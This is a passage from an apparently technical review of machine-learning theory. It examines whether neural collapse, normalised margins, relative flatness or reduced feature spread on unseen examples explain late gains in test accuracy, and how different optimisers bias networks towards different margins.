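| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.769 | 33.94 | 52.63 |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.748 | 32.04 | 63.53 |

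The more collapsed features did 11 to 25 percentage points worse on the new datasets. But they did better on the original classes in all three networks, and the late rise in test accuracy is on those classes. The projector also comes after the encoder, so its features differ from the encoder's in depth as well as in collapse.

Harun and colleagues provide strong evidence about transfer, but their comparisons between whole networks show no consistent link between collapse and accuracy on the original task. Fixing the projector of VGG17 as simplex ETFs, instead of training it, strengthened collapse and cut the error on the original classes from 15.10% to 12.62%. Yet an unmodified VGG17 had a lower error, 12.18%, although it had collapsed less than the version with the fixed projector.

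Even for transfer, collapse seems to do harm mainly when it removes distinctions that the new task needs. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) says that the trade-off reported in earlier work applies to tasks that move from coarse classes to finer ones, and that collapse in the final layer is compatible with strong transfer from large datasets to small ones. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that networks tend to transfer better when their features for the new dataset are more collapsed.

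### Equal collapse with unequal accuracy

Zhu and colleagues tested generalisation on the original task more directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and LBFGS, an algorithm that also estimates the curvature of the loss. With all three, the measures of collapse approached zero, but the networks' test accuracies differed notably.

Zhu and colleagues explain that a large network can produce the same collapsed training features in infinitely many ways, and that its answers on new pictures can differ depending on how it produces them. They conclude that collapse "cannot fully explain network generalization" and that researchers also need to study the layers that produce the features.

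They used the default version of LBFGS and note that other variants might generalise better or worse. Their measures of spread and angles ignore the overall length of the features and weights, so equally collapsed networks can have different margins. The experiment shows that the arrangement of the features does not determine test accuracy, but it leaves open whether margins could explain the differences in accuracy.

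Han and colleagues reduced collapse on CIFAR-10 by adding a penalty that kept the features of each class from clustering tightly, and the network generalised as well as one without the penalty. They also followed a small transformer through grokking on modular arithmetic. Its features began to cluster while it was still memorising the training problems, before it could solve new ones.

Tight clusters are therefore unnecessary for good accuracy, and they can form before accuracy becomes good. This is evidence against collapse as the cause of generalisation, but weaker evidence against wide margins as the cause. Features can be scattered and still all lie far from the decision boundary, so preventing collapse does not necessarily prevent wide margins.

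### Collapse on random labels

Neural collapse can also occur when the labels are random. Zhu and colleagues replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained ResNet-18 networks and simpler four-layer networks of various widths. Networks that were wide enough memorised every label, and wider networks collapsed more strongly. They formed the same kind of pattern as networks trained on true labels, with tight clusters around evenly spaced class means. But a network trained on random labels can do no better than chance on new pictures, however strongly it collapses.

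In *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, Hong and Ling proved a related result for data with a real but weak signal. The data are again two classes centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, now with $n$ training examples each in $d$ dimensions. To see how collapse can occur, take two neurons with weight vectors $\beta$ and $-\beta$, each of which outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. Suppose that

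$$\langle \beta, x\rangle = 1 \text{ for training examples of one class,} \qquad \langle \beta, x\rangle = -1 \text{ for those of the other.}$$

Every training example of the first class then has the feature $(1,0)$, and every training example of the second has $(0,1)$, which is perfect collapse. The conditions on $\beta$ are $2n$ linear equations in $d$ unknowns. If $d \ge 2n$, they have a solution with probability 1, no matter how strong the noise is.

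Test error can be very low when the noise is weak, but Hong and Ling show that it stays near 50% when the noise is strong, even though the training features still collapse. In their experiments, stochastic gradient descent was also slow to approach the collapsed solution when the noise was strong.

Training data can give little indication of the error rate on new examples. Suppose there are 100 training examples in 10,000 dimensions, and $\beta$ is the shortest vector that satisfies the equations. Moving the class centres from a distance of $\sigma$ from the origin to $10\sigma$ reduces the error rate on new examples from about 46% to practically zero, but it increases the distance from the training examples to the decision boundary (the margin divided by the length of $\beta$) only from about $10\sigma$ to $14\sigma$. In so many dimensions, $\beta$ can fit the noise in each training example,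 which moves that example away from the boundary but does not help with new ones.

Collapse and low test error can still occur together when the classes are well separated. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* proves this under the assumption that, for every class, a linear function of the input separates that class from all the others with a gap. This is a strong assumption for photographs.

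### The consequence for margins

At full collapse to a simplex ETF, the pairwise margins depend only on the number of classes and the lengths of the class means and weight vectors. This holds whether the labels are true or random, so two ten-class networks can have identical margins even if one classifies most new images correctly and the other only a tenth of them. The geometry of the class means therefore cannot explain generalisation by itself.

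A margin bound has the same problem if it uses one class of functions for both networks. If a coin toss decides the label of every picture, including the test pictures, every classifier has a test error of 50%. If the class of functions can also fit most such labellings of the training set with all margins above $\gamma$, the empirical term in the two-class bound of Kakade and colleagues is zero. The remaining terms must then add up to at least 0.5, or the bound would fail too often.

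None of the remaining terms depends on the labels, so a network trained on true labels with the same margins and function class gets the same guarantee, which allows an error of 50% or more.

Defenders of the margin explanation can reply that the bound also contains a capacity term, which may differ between the two networks. If fitting random labels takes larger weights, the network trained on true labels belongs to a smaller class of functions, with a lower Rademacher complexity. The AlexNet experiment by Bartlett and colleagues supports this reply, because the margins distinguished true labels from random ones only after they were normalised.

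In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) bound the gap between the spread on training data and the spread on unseen data by a term that depends on the size of the weights in the earlier layers. Two networks can therefore collapse equally on their training sets and still differ in spread on unseen data.

The reply defends margin bounds against the objection about random labels, but only by using information that the class means do not contain. It also makes the condition for explaining the late rise in test accuracy stricter, because the margins must grow faster than the measure of weight size that controls the capacity term.

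## The case that unseen examples or flatness explain the improvement

Test accuracy depends on where the features of new pictures lie, which margins on the training set do not measure. One alternative explanation is that, late in training, the features of unseen pictures also move closer to their class means, so fewer fall on the wrong side of a boundary. Another is that training reaches a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the weights or features have little effect on the loss.

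### Class-distance normalised variance

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure clustering one pair of classes at a time. Let $\mathrm{Var}_i$ be the average squared distance between the features of class $i$ and their mean $\mu_i$. The class-distance normalised variance of two classes is

$$V_{12} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_1 + \mathrm{Var}_2}{2\,\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2}.$$

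Like the NC1 measure, it does not fall if a network merely shrinks all its features by the same factor. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) prefers it to the plain variance, which ignores how far apart the means are.

A small $V$ limits the error of the nearest-mean rule, which assigns each picture to the class with the closest mean. Suppose the population means of classes 1 and 2 are a distance $D$ apart. The rule can misclassify a picture from class 1 only if the picture's feature is at least $D/2$ from $\mu_1$. By Chebyshev's inequality, this happens with probability at most $4\,\mathrm{Var}_1/D^2$. Averaging over the two classes, if they are equally common, gives an error rate of at most $4V_{12}$.

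For example, suppose the means for cat and dog are 10 apart, and features of new pictures have an average squared distance of 4 from their class mean. Then $V = 8/200 = 0.04$, and the nearest-mean rule misclassifies at most 16% of new pictures. If the average squared distance falls to 1, the limit falls to 4%. The network could label every training picture correctly both before and after this drop.

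Galanti and colleagues prove a looser bound for $C$ balanced classes whose means are each estimated from $n$ examples. The expected error is at most $16(C-1)(1+1/n)$ times the average $V$, or about 64% and 16% in the example. Both bounds overestimate the error on well-behaved data. Even if all the variance of 4 lay along the line between the means, Gaussian features would give an error rate of only about 0.6%.

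### From training pictures to new ones

Neural collapse makes $V$ small on the training set, but the error bound needs it to be small in the whole population. Galanti and colleagues connect the two with

$$V_{\text{population}} \;\le\; (V_{\text{training}} + B)\,(1 + A)^2 .$$

Here $A$ measures the errors in the estimated class means relative to the distance between the true means. $B$ also includes errors in the average squared length of the features, relative to the squared distance between the training means.

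Both corrections are small if the training pictures are independent draws from each class, the class means stay well apart, and averages over the training features are close to their population values. The last condition is the hardest to establish because the features were learned from those same pictures. Galanti and colleagues use Rademacher complexity to bound the errors in these averages. For ReLU networks, their bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per class but grows with the product of the layers' norms.

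The corrections are needed because the training features can collapse perfectly even when the labels are random. In that case, every class has the same distribution of new pictures, so the population means coincide and $A$ is infinite.

Galanti and colleagues trained wide ResNets and plain convolutional networks on four image datasets, using 5 to 60 classes and 20 random starts per setting. During training, $V$ fell on both the training pictures and new pictures from the same classes. This is compatible with Hui and colleagues' finding that test spread levels off above zero. But the Galanti result covers training as a whole, so it does not show how much of the fall came after training error reached zero, or whether the fall matched a late rise in accuracy.

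### Spread along the line between two means

$V$ counts spread in every direction, although only movement along the line between two means can carry a feature past the midpoint. In *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti therefore use a directional version,

$$\tilde V_{ij} = \frac{u^\top \Sigma_i\, u}{\|\mu_i - \mu_j\|^2},$$

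where $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance of the features of class $i$ and $u$ is the unit vector pointing from $\mu_i$ to $\mu_j$. If the means are known, the probability that the nearest-mean rule prefers class $j$ on a picture of class $i$ is at most $4\tilde V_{ij}$.

If the variance along the line in the cat and dog example is only 0.25 out of the total of 4, $\tilde V$ is 0.0025 and the limit on the error is 1% instead of 16%. No bound that uses only this variance can multiply $\tilde V$ by a factor smaller than 4, because the error can come arbitrarily close to $4\tilde V$ when a class's features take just two positions along the line.

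The multi-class theorem also allows for means estimated from $m \ge 10$ labelled pictures per class. When all classes have the same total variance, it becomes

$$\text{error} \le \frac{1}{C}\sum_i \sum_{j\ne i}\Big[4\tilde V_{ij} + \big(\sqrt{E^1_{ij}}+\sqrt{E^2_{ij}}+\sqrt{E^3_{ij}}\big)^2\Big],$$

$$E^1 = \frac{4}{m}\Big(V^2+\frac{V}{4}\Big),\qquad E^2=\frac{V}{m},\qquad E^3=\frac{\Theta+2(m-1)V^2}{m^3}.$$

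In these formulas, $V$ is twice the measure of Galanti and colleagues because its definition omits the 2 in the denominator. $\Theta$ allows for outliers. It is the average fourth power of the distance to the class mean, summed over the two classes and divided by the fourth power of the distance between the means.

If every feature in the example lies at distance 2 from its mean, estimating the means from 10 labelled pictures per class adds 4.1 percentage points to the limit. Using 100 pictures per class adds 0.4 points, and using 5,000 adds less than 0.01 points. These pictures must be independent of the ones that trained the network, so the network's own training set cannot be used.

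Luthra and colleagues tested the idea on four kinds of self-supervised networks, which learn features without labels, training them for 1,000 epochs on a subset of ImageNet. The directional measure started between 0.5 and 2 and fell to between about 1/32 and 1/8, while the total measure fell only modestly and sometimes rose for a while. On two-class tasks, the bound followed the measured error closely and dropped below the 50% error rate of random guessing once there were enough labelled images. With ten classes, even an average $\tilde V$ of 1/32 would give a vacuous bound of 1.125, because the bound adds up the errors over the nine other classes.

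These networks have no training error to bring to zero, so the experiments do not show what happens in the terminal phase, but they show that useful clustering can occur without full variability collapse. The explanation could therefore apply to networks that improve late but stay well short of collapse.

The directional measure also has a simple relationship to the margin. Suppose the weight vectors equal the class means, all of the same length, and the means lie a distance $D$ apart. The margin at a class mean is then $D^2/2$. If new features have standard deviation $\tau$ along the line between the means, their score gaps have standard deviation $D\tau$. The squared ratio of this standard deviation to the margin is $4\tau^2/D^2$, which equals $4\tilde V$, the limit on the error.

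This explanation therefore includes a measure of how far unseen examples scatter, which the margin account lacks. It does not explain why training on a fixed set of pictures should keep reducing that scatter.

### Grokking and the spread of unseen examples

Sakamoto and Sato offer a possible reason. They start with a bound for the network's own last layer, which avoids the need to assume that it agrees with the nearest-mean rule. Let $s_c^2$ be the population variance of the features of class $c$. Let $a_{c,k}$ be the distance from the population mean of class $c$ to the boundary with class $k$, or zero if the mean is on the wrong side. Their Theorem 3.2 is equivalent to

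$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \sum_c \pi_c \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{s_c^2}{s_c^2 + a_{c,k}^2}.$$

If three classes form a simplex ETF, with class means and weight vectors of length 1, each mean is about 0.87 from each boundary. The bound is 50% if the features of new pictures lie at distance 0.5 from their class means and 2.6% if they lie at distance 0.1, although the class means and the classifier are the same in both cases.

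Sakamoto and Sato then need the variance of features from new examples to follow the variance of training features. Their Theorem 4.1 bounds the difference between the two, after rescaling the features so that the longest has length 1, but the constants in its proof are very large. With 5,000 examples per class and inputs of 784 numbers, the size of an MNIST picture, the bound is more than 60, although the rescaled variance cannot exceed 1. At this sample size, the theorem does not rule out training features that collapse completely while the features of new examples remain as scattered as possible.

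Another theorem covers gradient descent on squared error with step size $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$. Fitting the training set takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, while collapse takes a number proportional to $1/(\lambda\eta)$, apart from logarithmic factors. A weight decay of 0.01 could therefore make collapse take about 100 times as long as fitting. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the first layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples.

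To test these ideas, Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer network on MNIST with starting weights eight times the usual size, a known way to induce grokking. While the network was overfitting, it separated the training pictures, but the features of unseen pictures were widely scattered and many lay on the wrong side of the boundary. By step 100,000, the features of unseen pictures were much more tightly clustered and test accuracy was 88%. In averages over five random starts, the spread of the training features fell at about the time test accuracy rose, and stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier.

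The timing supports the explanation, but weight decay also shrinks the weights, which could increase normalised margins. Changing the strength of weight decay therefore cannot show whether the smaller spread or the larger normalised margin improved accuracy. The timing also differs from what Han and colleagues found in a transformer learning modular arithmetic, where training features began to cluster during memorisation. Both results could fit the explanation if accuracy depends on the spread of features from unseen examples, but then the spread of training features would be an unreliable substitute.

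### Relative flatness

The flatness explanation starts from the curvature of the loss. Plain curvature is a poor measure of flatness, because rescaling the layers can change it without changing any output. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, therefore combine curvature with the size of the weights. Han and colleagues use this measure for the last layer:

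$$\kappa = \sum_{c,c'} \langle w_c, w_{c'}\rangle\, \mathrm{Tr}(H_{c,c'}).$$

$H_{c,c'}$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weight vectors $w_c$ and $w_{c'}$, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up its diagonal. Despite the name "relative flatness", a low value means a flat loss and a high value a sharp one. For cross-entropy, Han and colleagues calculate a simpler upper bound, the average over training examples of

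$$\|W\|_F^2\,\|h\|^2\,\big(1-\|p\|^2\big),$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. The last factor is zero when the network is certain and reaches its maximum of $1-1/C$ when it considers all classes equally likely.

The theoretical case for flatness splits the gap between training and test loss into two parts. One depends on how well the training features represent the population, and the other on how much the loss changes when features move slightly. *FAM* (Adilova, Abourayya and colleagues, 2023) explains that relative flatness exactly describes the second part at a local minimum, if small changes to a feature do not change its correct label. A network whose loss becomes flatter late in training would then handle new pictures better if their features were close to training features.

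Petzka and colleagues found support for the flatness explanation in 110 minima of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The gap between training and test loss correlated more strongly with relative flatness than with ordinary flatness or the size of the weights. On artificial data, the correlation disappeared when nearby features could have different correct labels.

### The theorem linking collapse to flatness

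Han and colleagues prove that a fully collapsed network becomes flat as its last-layer weights grow. They express the result in terms of the scale of the weights and the distance of the class means from their centre. Rewriting it with the pairwise margin $\gamma$, which is the same for all pairs at full collapse, gives

$$\kappa \;\le\; C(C-1)^2\,\gamma^2 e^{-\gamma}.$$

For ten classes, the right side is about 3.7 at a margin of 10 and 0.0007 at a margin of 20. The theorem assumes that the centre of the class means does not drift too far from the origin.

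In this case, large raw margins make the network flat, so flatness is not an alternative to the margin explanation. Flatness also has the same weakness as raw margins. Han and colleagues acknowledge that increasing the last-layer weights lowers their measure without changing the collapsed features. Training on random labels can also produce collapse, so a network can be almost perfectly flat and still do no better than chance on new pictures.

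### Interventions on collapse and flatness

Han and colleagues reduced collapse on CIFAR-10 by adding a term to the loss that rewarded a large class-distance normalised variance. They trained a ResNet-18 with it for 250 epochs. Over three random starts, features became less clustered and the angles between class means moved away from those of a simplex ETF, but validation accuracy stayed at about 78% and relative flatness hardly changed.

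A reward ten times as strong made training unstable, and a weaker one did almost nothing. With data augmentation and a ResNet-18 adapted to small images, accuracy rose to 94%, but the reward no longer prevented clustering. The evidence that networks don't need collapse therefore comes from a fairly inaccurate classifier.

To discourage flatness, Han and colleagues rewarded a high $\kappa$ instead. They fixed the length of every feature at 1 and capped the norm of the last-layer weights to keep training stable. Besides CIFAR-10, they tested a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes and two language models on SST-5, a sentiment dataset with five labels. Training accuracy approached 100% in every case, but validation accuracy fell. The last column of the table follows from the weight cap and the number of classes.

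| Dataset | Network | Usual accuracy (%) | Accuracy with sharpness reward (%) | $\kappa$ with reward | Highest possible $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 78 | 60 | 2,210 | 2,250 |
| ImageNet-100 | ViT-Tiny | 42 | 38 | 22,213 | 22,275 |
| SST-5 | TinyBERT | 44 | 38 | Above 700 | 720 |
| SST-5 | DistilGPT2 | 45 | 37 | Above 600 | 720 |

In further runs on CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues removed the reward at epoch 200. Validation accuracy recovered to about 78%, and $\kappa$ fell to 1.91. They conclude that relative flatness is necessary for good generalisation.

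However, the reward for sharpness also made the margins very small for the size of the weights, so the margin explanation predicts lower accuracy too. On CIFAR-10, $\kappa$ reached 98% of its maximum, which is possible only if the network gave nearly equal probabilities to all ten classes. If all examples were alike and the wrong classes shared their probability equally, the correct class's score would exceed each of the others by at most about 1.9. A simplex ETF with the same weight norm and feature length would give a gap of about 17.6.

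The recovery is also hard to interpret. When Han and colleagues removed the reward, they also raised the learning rate tenfold, started a new schedule for lowering it and added weight decay, any of which could have helped. Sharp networks also did not always do badly. With a reward one tenth as strong, $\kappa$ stayed high but accuracy was only slightly below 78%. With a tighter weight cap, accuracy was about 75%. These results count against the claim that flatness is necessary.

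*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) identifies a further problem with the simplified formula. Adding the same vector to every class's weight vector changes all scores by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, but it can make the formula's value arbitrarily large. The reward can therefore affect two networks differently even if their predictions are identical. Subtracting the average weight vector from each class's weight vector before applying the formula solves this problem. Opazo's long runs on CIFAR-10 again showed a large, reversible loss of generalisation, but gave less consistent evidence that the reward specifically delays generalisation after memorisation.

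### Flat networks that still memorise

Making a network flatter does not necessarily make it generalise. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition with sharpness-aware minimisation, which reduces the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights. Without weight decay, the networks became much flatter but continued to memorise. Weight decay alone led to grokking, and combining the two methods led to it up to four times sooner, counted in epochs.

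Harwani also constructs two networks that fit the same training set. Their inputs are lists of $+1$s and $-1$s, and the correct answer is the product of the first two entries. One network has a separate neuron for each training example and outputs zero for every new input. The other uses neurons that respond to patterns shared by many inputs, and it is always right. Both have the same total curvature, so this measure of flatness cannot distinguish them. If the training set is large enough, the network that generalises has smaller weights, so weight size can distinguish them, as could a normalised margin.

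Solutions that generalise may even be sharper than ones that memorise. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) argues that this happens in modular arithmetic, where the general solution needs waves to combine in a precise pattern, and small changes to the weights would destroy that pattern. The paper also argues that flat minima should be more useful for image classification, where they can protect against noise in the input.

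Flatness could explain the late rise in test accuracy only if a network that is already fairly flat benefits from becoming flatter. Han and colleagues report that discouraging flatness harms generalisation, but that encouraging it does not substantially improve it. The rise is usually less than a percentage point, so a small benefit could still account for it. To show that it does, an experiment would have to make networks flatter after training error reaches zero while holding their normalised margins fixed.

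## Whether margins grow once the size of the weights is removed

Both sides accept that raw margins keep growing as the training loss falls, but they disagree about whether this growth helps explain the rise in test accuracy. A network can widen every margin just by enlarging its weights, without changing its answers or its test error. The margin explanation therefore holds only if margins grow faster than the weights.

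### Multiplying the last layer by ten

If a network's last layer has no bias terms, multiplying that layer's weights by 10 makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. If the function class $\mathcal{F}$ in the Multiclass Margin Bound stayed the same, the capacity term $4\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{F})/\gamma$ would fall to a tenth of its value, and repeating the multiplication would bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

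However, the class has to contain the enlarged network. Gao and colleagues let $\mathcal{F}$ range over all values of the weights and also assume that $K$, the largest score difference in the class, is finite. These conditions conflict, because unlimited weights give unlimited score differences. The complexity is also infinite, because multiplying every function in $\mathcal{F}$ by 10 gives back the same class but multiplies its complexity by 10, and no positive finite number is ten times itself, so the bound, read literally, is infinite.

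A cap on the weights solves this. Let $\mathcal{F}_B$ contain only networks whose last-layer weights have norm at most $B$, with the earlier layers limited in some fixed way. Then $\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{F}_B) = B\,\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{F}_1)$ and $K_B = B K_1$, so the capacity term is

$$\frac{4\,\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{F}_B)}{\gamma} = 4\,\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{F}_1)\,\frac{B}{\gamma}.$$

The log-log term also depends on $B$ and $\gamma$ only through $B/\gamma$, because $K_B/\gamma = K_1 B/\gamma$. In the toy problem with cats, dogs and ships, $B/\gamma$ for the smallest margin is $4/1$ before the multiplication and $40/10$ after it, so the capacity term for that pair stays at $16\,\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{F}_1)$.

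The link between a vanishing loss and an unlimited smallest margin does not show by itself that the bound tightens, even if the cap is set at 40 before training starts. With that cap, the class stays fixed and the term falls from 160 to 16 times the complexity as the weights grow. But the enlarged network gives the same answers as the original, so its guarantee covers the original too. The original network therefore had the better guarantee all along, and the apparent tightening comes only from how the bound was applied.

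In the 4,000-epoch CIFAR-10 run by Soudry and colleagues, whether the margin grew relative to the weights may depend on which layers are included in the divisor. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the negative logarithm of the average training loss, a rough measure of the margin, rose 68%, from 6.2 to 10.4. The norm of the last-layer weights rose only 36%, so the margin divided by that norm rose by about a quarter. But if one earlier layer's norm also grew by 36%, the product of the two norms would have risen 84%, and the margin divided by that product would have fallen.

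### Linear classifiers on fixed features

The reply to the scaling objection is that gradient descent does more than enlarge the weights. It also turns them towards a direction with a wider margin. Soudry and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers. If the features are fixed and a linear classifier can separate the two classes, the weight vector after $t$ steps is

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t),$$

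where $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector of the support vector machine and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The length of $w(t)$ goes to infinity, while its direction approaches that of $\hat{w}$, which has the widest possible margin for its length.

The normalised margin grows because the loss has an exponential tail. When the loss is $e^{-\text{margin}}$, each example pulls the weights towards itself with strength $e^{-\text{margin}}$, so examples with small margins pull hardest. Suppose one class has examples at $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$, the other class has their mirror images through the origin, and the weight vector is $(4, 0)$. The margins are 2 and 6, so the first example pulls about 55 times as hard as the second and turns the weights upwards. Lengthening $(4,0)$ to $(40,0)$ would leave the normalised margin at 0.5, but turning it to the direction $(1,1)$ raises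 it to 1.41. In that direction the two examples pull equally hard, so the weights stop turning.

The normalised margin approaches its maximum very slowly. After $t$ steps, its shortfall shrinks like $1/\log t$, while the loss falls like $1/t$. At that rate, halving the shortfall that remains after 1,000 steps takes until step one million, and halving it again takes until step one trillion. Soudry and colleagues offer this as a reason to continue training when the loss is already tiny. An ordinary run could also stop well short of the widest margin.

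The theorem holds for any starting point and any small enough constant learning rate, and a version for cross-entropy covers several classes. Its main limitation is that it assumes fixed features. Soudry and colleagues note that it applies to the last layer of a deep network if the features stop changing, or to any single layer if only that layer is trained and the ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) stop switching on and off. Neither case describes neural collapse, because the features are still changing during it.

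### Networks that train every layer

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks that learn their features. They require the network to be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights $\theta$ by $a$ multiplies its scores by $a^k$ for some fixed $k$. A plain ReLU network without added constants has this property, with $k$ equal to the number of layers. If $p$ is the smallest margin, the natural normalised margin is

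$$\bar\gamma = \frac{p}{\|\theta\|^k}.$$

This quantity can briefly decrease, so Lyu and Li track a smoothed version, $\tilde\gamma = \log(1/L)/\|\theta\|^k$, where $L$ is the total loss. They prove that under gradient flow $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases once the loss is small enough.

The proof splits the movement of the weights into a part that changes their length $r = \|\theta\|$ and a part that changes their direction $\hat\theta = \theta/r$. It arrives at

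$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma \;\ge\; k\,\Big(\frac{d}{dt}\log r\Big)^{-1}\Big\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}\Big\|^2 .$$

The right side is positive whenever the weights change direction, so any such change increases the smoothed margin, while growth in their length alone does not.

For homogeneous networks, dividing all the weights by their norm repairs the argument of Gao and colleagues. The network's predictions do not change, the weights now have norm 1, and the smallest margin is $\bar\gamma$. The class of networks with norm at most 1 stays the same throughout training, and so does its complexity $\mathfrak{R}_1$. For balanced classes, the capacity term is then at most $4(C-1)\,\mathfrak{R}_1/\bar\gamma$, which falls as the normalised margin rises.

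It is much less clear that the theorem describes real image classifiers. For cross-entropy, the guarantee starts once the total loss is below $\log 2$, which for 50,000 images means an average loss below 0.000014. The run by Soudry and colleagues had not reached this threshold after 4,000 epochs. Even below the threshold, the smoothed and true margins can differ by $\log N/\|\theta\|^k$ for the exponential loss. With 50,000 images, $\log N$ is 10.8, which is larger than the smallest margin of the VGG networks in the April paper by Gao and colleagues, at most about 8.5. The smoothed margin could therefore rise substantially while the true margin fell.

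The theorem also doesn't cover training with weight decay, or networks such as ResNet and DenseNet, whose skip connections break homogeneity. For gradient descent with ordinary step sizes, Lyu and Li assume a smooth network, which rules out ReLU.

Lyu and Li's experiments suggest that the normalised margin does grow, but slowly. In convolutional networks trained on MNIST at a constant learning rate of 0.01, it kept rising after the networks fitted the data, but was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. They then raised the learning rate as the loss fell, which brought the margin to about 0.0012 and the loss below $10^{-800}$. Networks with bias terms behaved the same way, although the theorem does not cover them.

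The weights approach the direction of a point that meets the first-order conditions for an optimum. In a deep network, such a point can have a narrower margin than others, so the theorem also does not guarantee the widest margin.

### Models that reach neural collapse

In the unconstrained features model, the widest margin has an exact formula. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, proved that for $C$ classes with $n$ examples each,

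$$p \;\le\; \frac{\|W\|_F^2 + \|H\|_F^2}{2(C-1)\sqrt{n}},$$

with equality only when the features $H$ and last-layer weights $W$ have fully collapsed and $\|W\|_F = \|H\|_F$. Their guarantee that gradient flow approaches a point meeting the first-order conditions applies once the total loss is below $\log 2$.

Ji and colleagues give an example in which those conditions are not enough. Four classes have one example each, their features form a cross of two opposite pairs, and each weight vector equals its feature. The gradient is parallel to the weights and features, so training only lengthens them. The loss goes to zero and the raw margin grows without limit, but the normalised margin stays at three quarters of its maximum, so the scaling objection applies in full. They also show that such points are saddles, so a small sideways push can start the network moving towards a wider margin. Garrod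 and colleagues later proved that training reaches full collapse, but only from a special family of starting weights.

Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, analysed a two-layer ReLU network with actual inputs instead of assuming free features. They assume that any two inputs from the same class have a positive inner product and any two from different classes a negative one. They also assume very small starting weights, balanced between the layers, and further conditions that differ between the two-class and multi-class cases. In the first phase of training, the weights stay small while the neurons turn towards the data, which makes the features of different classes perpendicular. The bias towards wide margins then lines up the features within each class.

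The collapse is only partial. Features of one class end up pointing the same way but can differ in length, and the class means are perpendicular. For several classes, the last-layer weights approach a simplex ETF, though the vectors may need rescaling. Min and colleagues report that simple real data approximately meet the condition on inner products. Raw photographs cannot meet it exactly because brightness values are never negative, so two photographs cannot have a negative inner product. Subtracting an average photograph first can help.

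| Result | What training adjusts | Main assumptions | Where the weights head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soudry and colleagues | One linear layer | Fixed, separable features; small steps | The widest margin |
| Lyu and Li | Every layer | Homogeneous network; small loss; no weight decay | A first-order point, perhaps not the widest margin |
| Ji and colleagues | Last layer and free features | Balanced classes; small loss; no weight decay | A first-order point; only collapse gives the widest margin |
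| Min and colleagues | Both layers of a ReLU network | Inputs correlated by class; tiny starting weights | Features collapsed in direction, with a wide-margin last layer |

By the formula of Ji and colleagues, the margin is at its maximum at full collapse if the features and every layer's weights are held to a fixed size. The bound then predicts no further gain in test accuracy, so margins cannot explain any gain that occurs after full collapse.

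The formula does not count the weights of the earlier layers, and many settings of those weights can produce the same collapsed features. Those weights could therefore shrink without changing the features, which would raise Lyu and Li's margin. Any such gain would come from the smaller weights and not from the geometry of the class means.

### Other optimisers widen other margins

All four theorems concern plain gradient descent or gradient flow. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam's weights did not approach the same direction, even after two million epochs on a small dataset. The weights separated the classes, but not with the widest margin possible for their Euclidean norm.

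The difference comes from the norm used to measure the size of an optimiser's step. Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size, which can be measured in any norm. In a follow-up to the work of Soudry and colleagues, Gunasekar and colleagues show that for linear classifiers it approaches the widest margin in that same norm. Sign descent moves every weight up or down by the same amount, so it widens the margin divided by the largest absolute weight (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Muon replaces each update matrix with one whose singular values are all 1. Without momentum, it is steepest descent in the spectral norm, so it widens the margin divided by the most that the weight matrix can stretch a unit vector.

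Suppose the training set has one example at $(3,1)$ and one of the other class at $(-3,-1)$. Gradient descent from zero moves the weights along $(3,1)$, and sign descent moves them along $(1,1)$. Both resulting classifiers label the two examples correctly, but their boundaries differ, so they label some new inputs differently.

Adam is similar to sign descent. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues that Adam approaches the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin on linear models, and a conjecture that the same holds for homogeneous networks. They also cite Xie and Li's result that if AdamW converges, it must converge to a point satisfying the first-order optimality conditions for minimizing the training loss with a cap on the size of the largest weight.

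The margin that Adam favours can change during a run because of a small constant $\epsilon$ in its update. Adam divides each gradient $g$ by roughly $|g| + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is usually $10^{-8}$. While $|g|$ is much larger than $\epsilon$, the step is close to $+1$ or $-1$, as in sign descent. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that once the margin passes about $\log(1/\epsilon)$, which is 18.4 for the usual $\epsilon$, the gradients are so small that the step becomes proportional to $g$. Weight decay then acts like a penalty on the Euclidean norm.

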